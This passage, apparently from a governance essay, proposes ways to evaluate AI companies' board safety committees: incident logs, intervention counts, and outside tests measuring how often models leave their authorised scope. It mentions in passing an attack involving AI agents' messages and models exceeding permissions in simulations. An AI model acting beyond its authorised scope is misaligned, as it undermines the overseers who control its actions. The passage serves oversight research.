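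Researchers could compare Google, Meta and xAI, which signed the Accord, with Microsoft, which did not. They could record when each board designates its committee and whether an incident or public criticism came shortly before. They should also record incidents that did not lead to a committee, since counting only boards that acted would make the link between incidents and committees seem stronger than it is.

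Outsiders could compare outcomes by running the same tests on every major model from before and after its developer formed a committee. OpenAI's simulation could serve as a template if an outside organisation ran it and kept some of the tasks secret so that developers could not train for them. The share of runs in which a model leaves its authorised scope would be the closest equivalent to an emissions figure. Models change for many reasons, so a fall in that share at one company would be weak evidence that its committee had an effect. The evidence would be much stronger if the share fell after each committee formed and did not fall at companies without one.

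A log of serious incidents would be the most useful record for testing the prediction about information. It would show when staff first noticed each problem, when the committee heard about it, and when the company acted. If the committee usually hears only after the company has acted, it is reviewing decisions rather than making them. Developers could publish the dates a year late and without technical details, which should avoid helping attackers.

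Interventions should be counted as a share of the models reviewed, since two formal delays would suggest a demanding committee if it had reviewed five models and a relaxed one if it had reviewed fifty. Comparing the safety documents the committee received with the versions OpenAI published would also show whether its members had corrected any claims.

OpenAI must report publicly at least once a year on progress towards its mission, and its first report was due around late October 2026. The report could include most of these figures, but the California suit may be the more likely source because a court can order a company to hand over documents. If minutes show that managers told the committee about the agents' messages in the spring, better information alone would not have prevented the attack. If the committee first heard about the messages in July, it lacked the information it needed, as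 BP's directors did.
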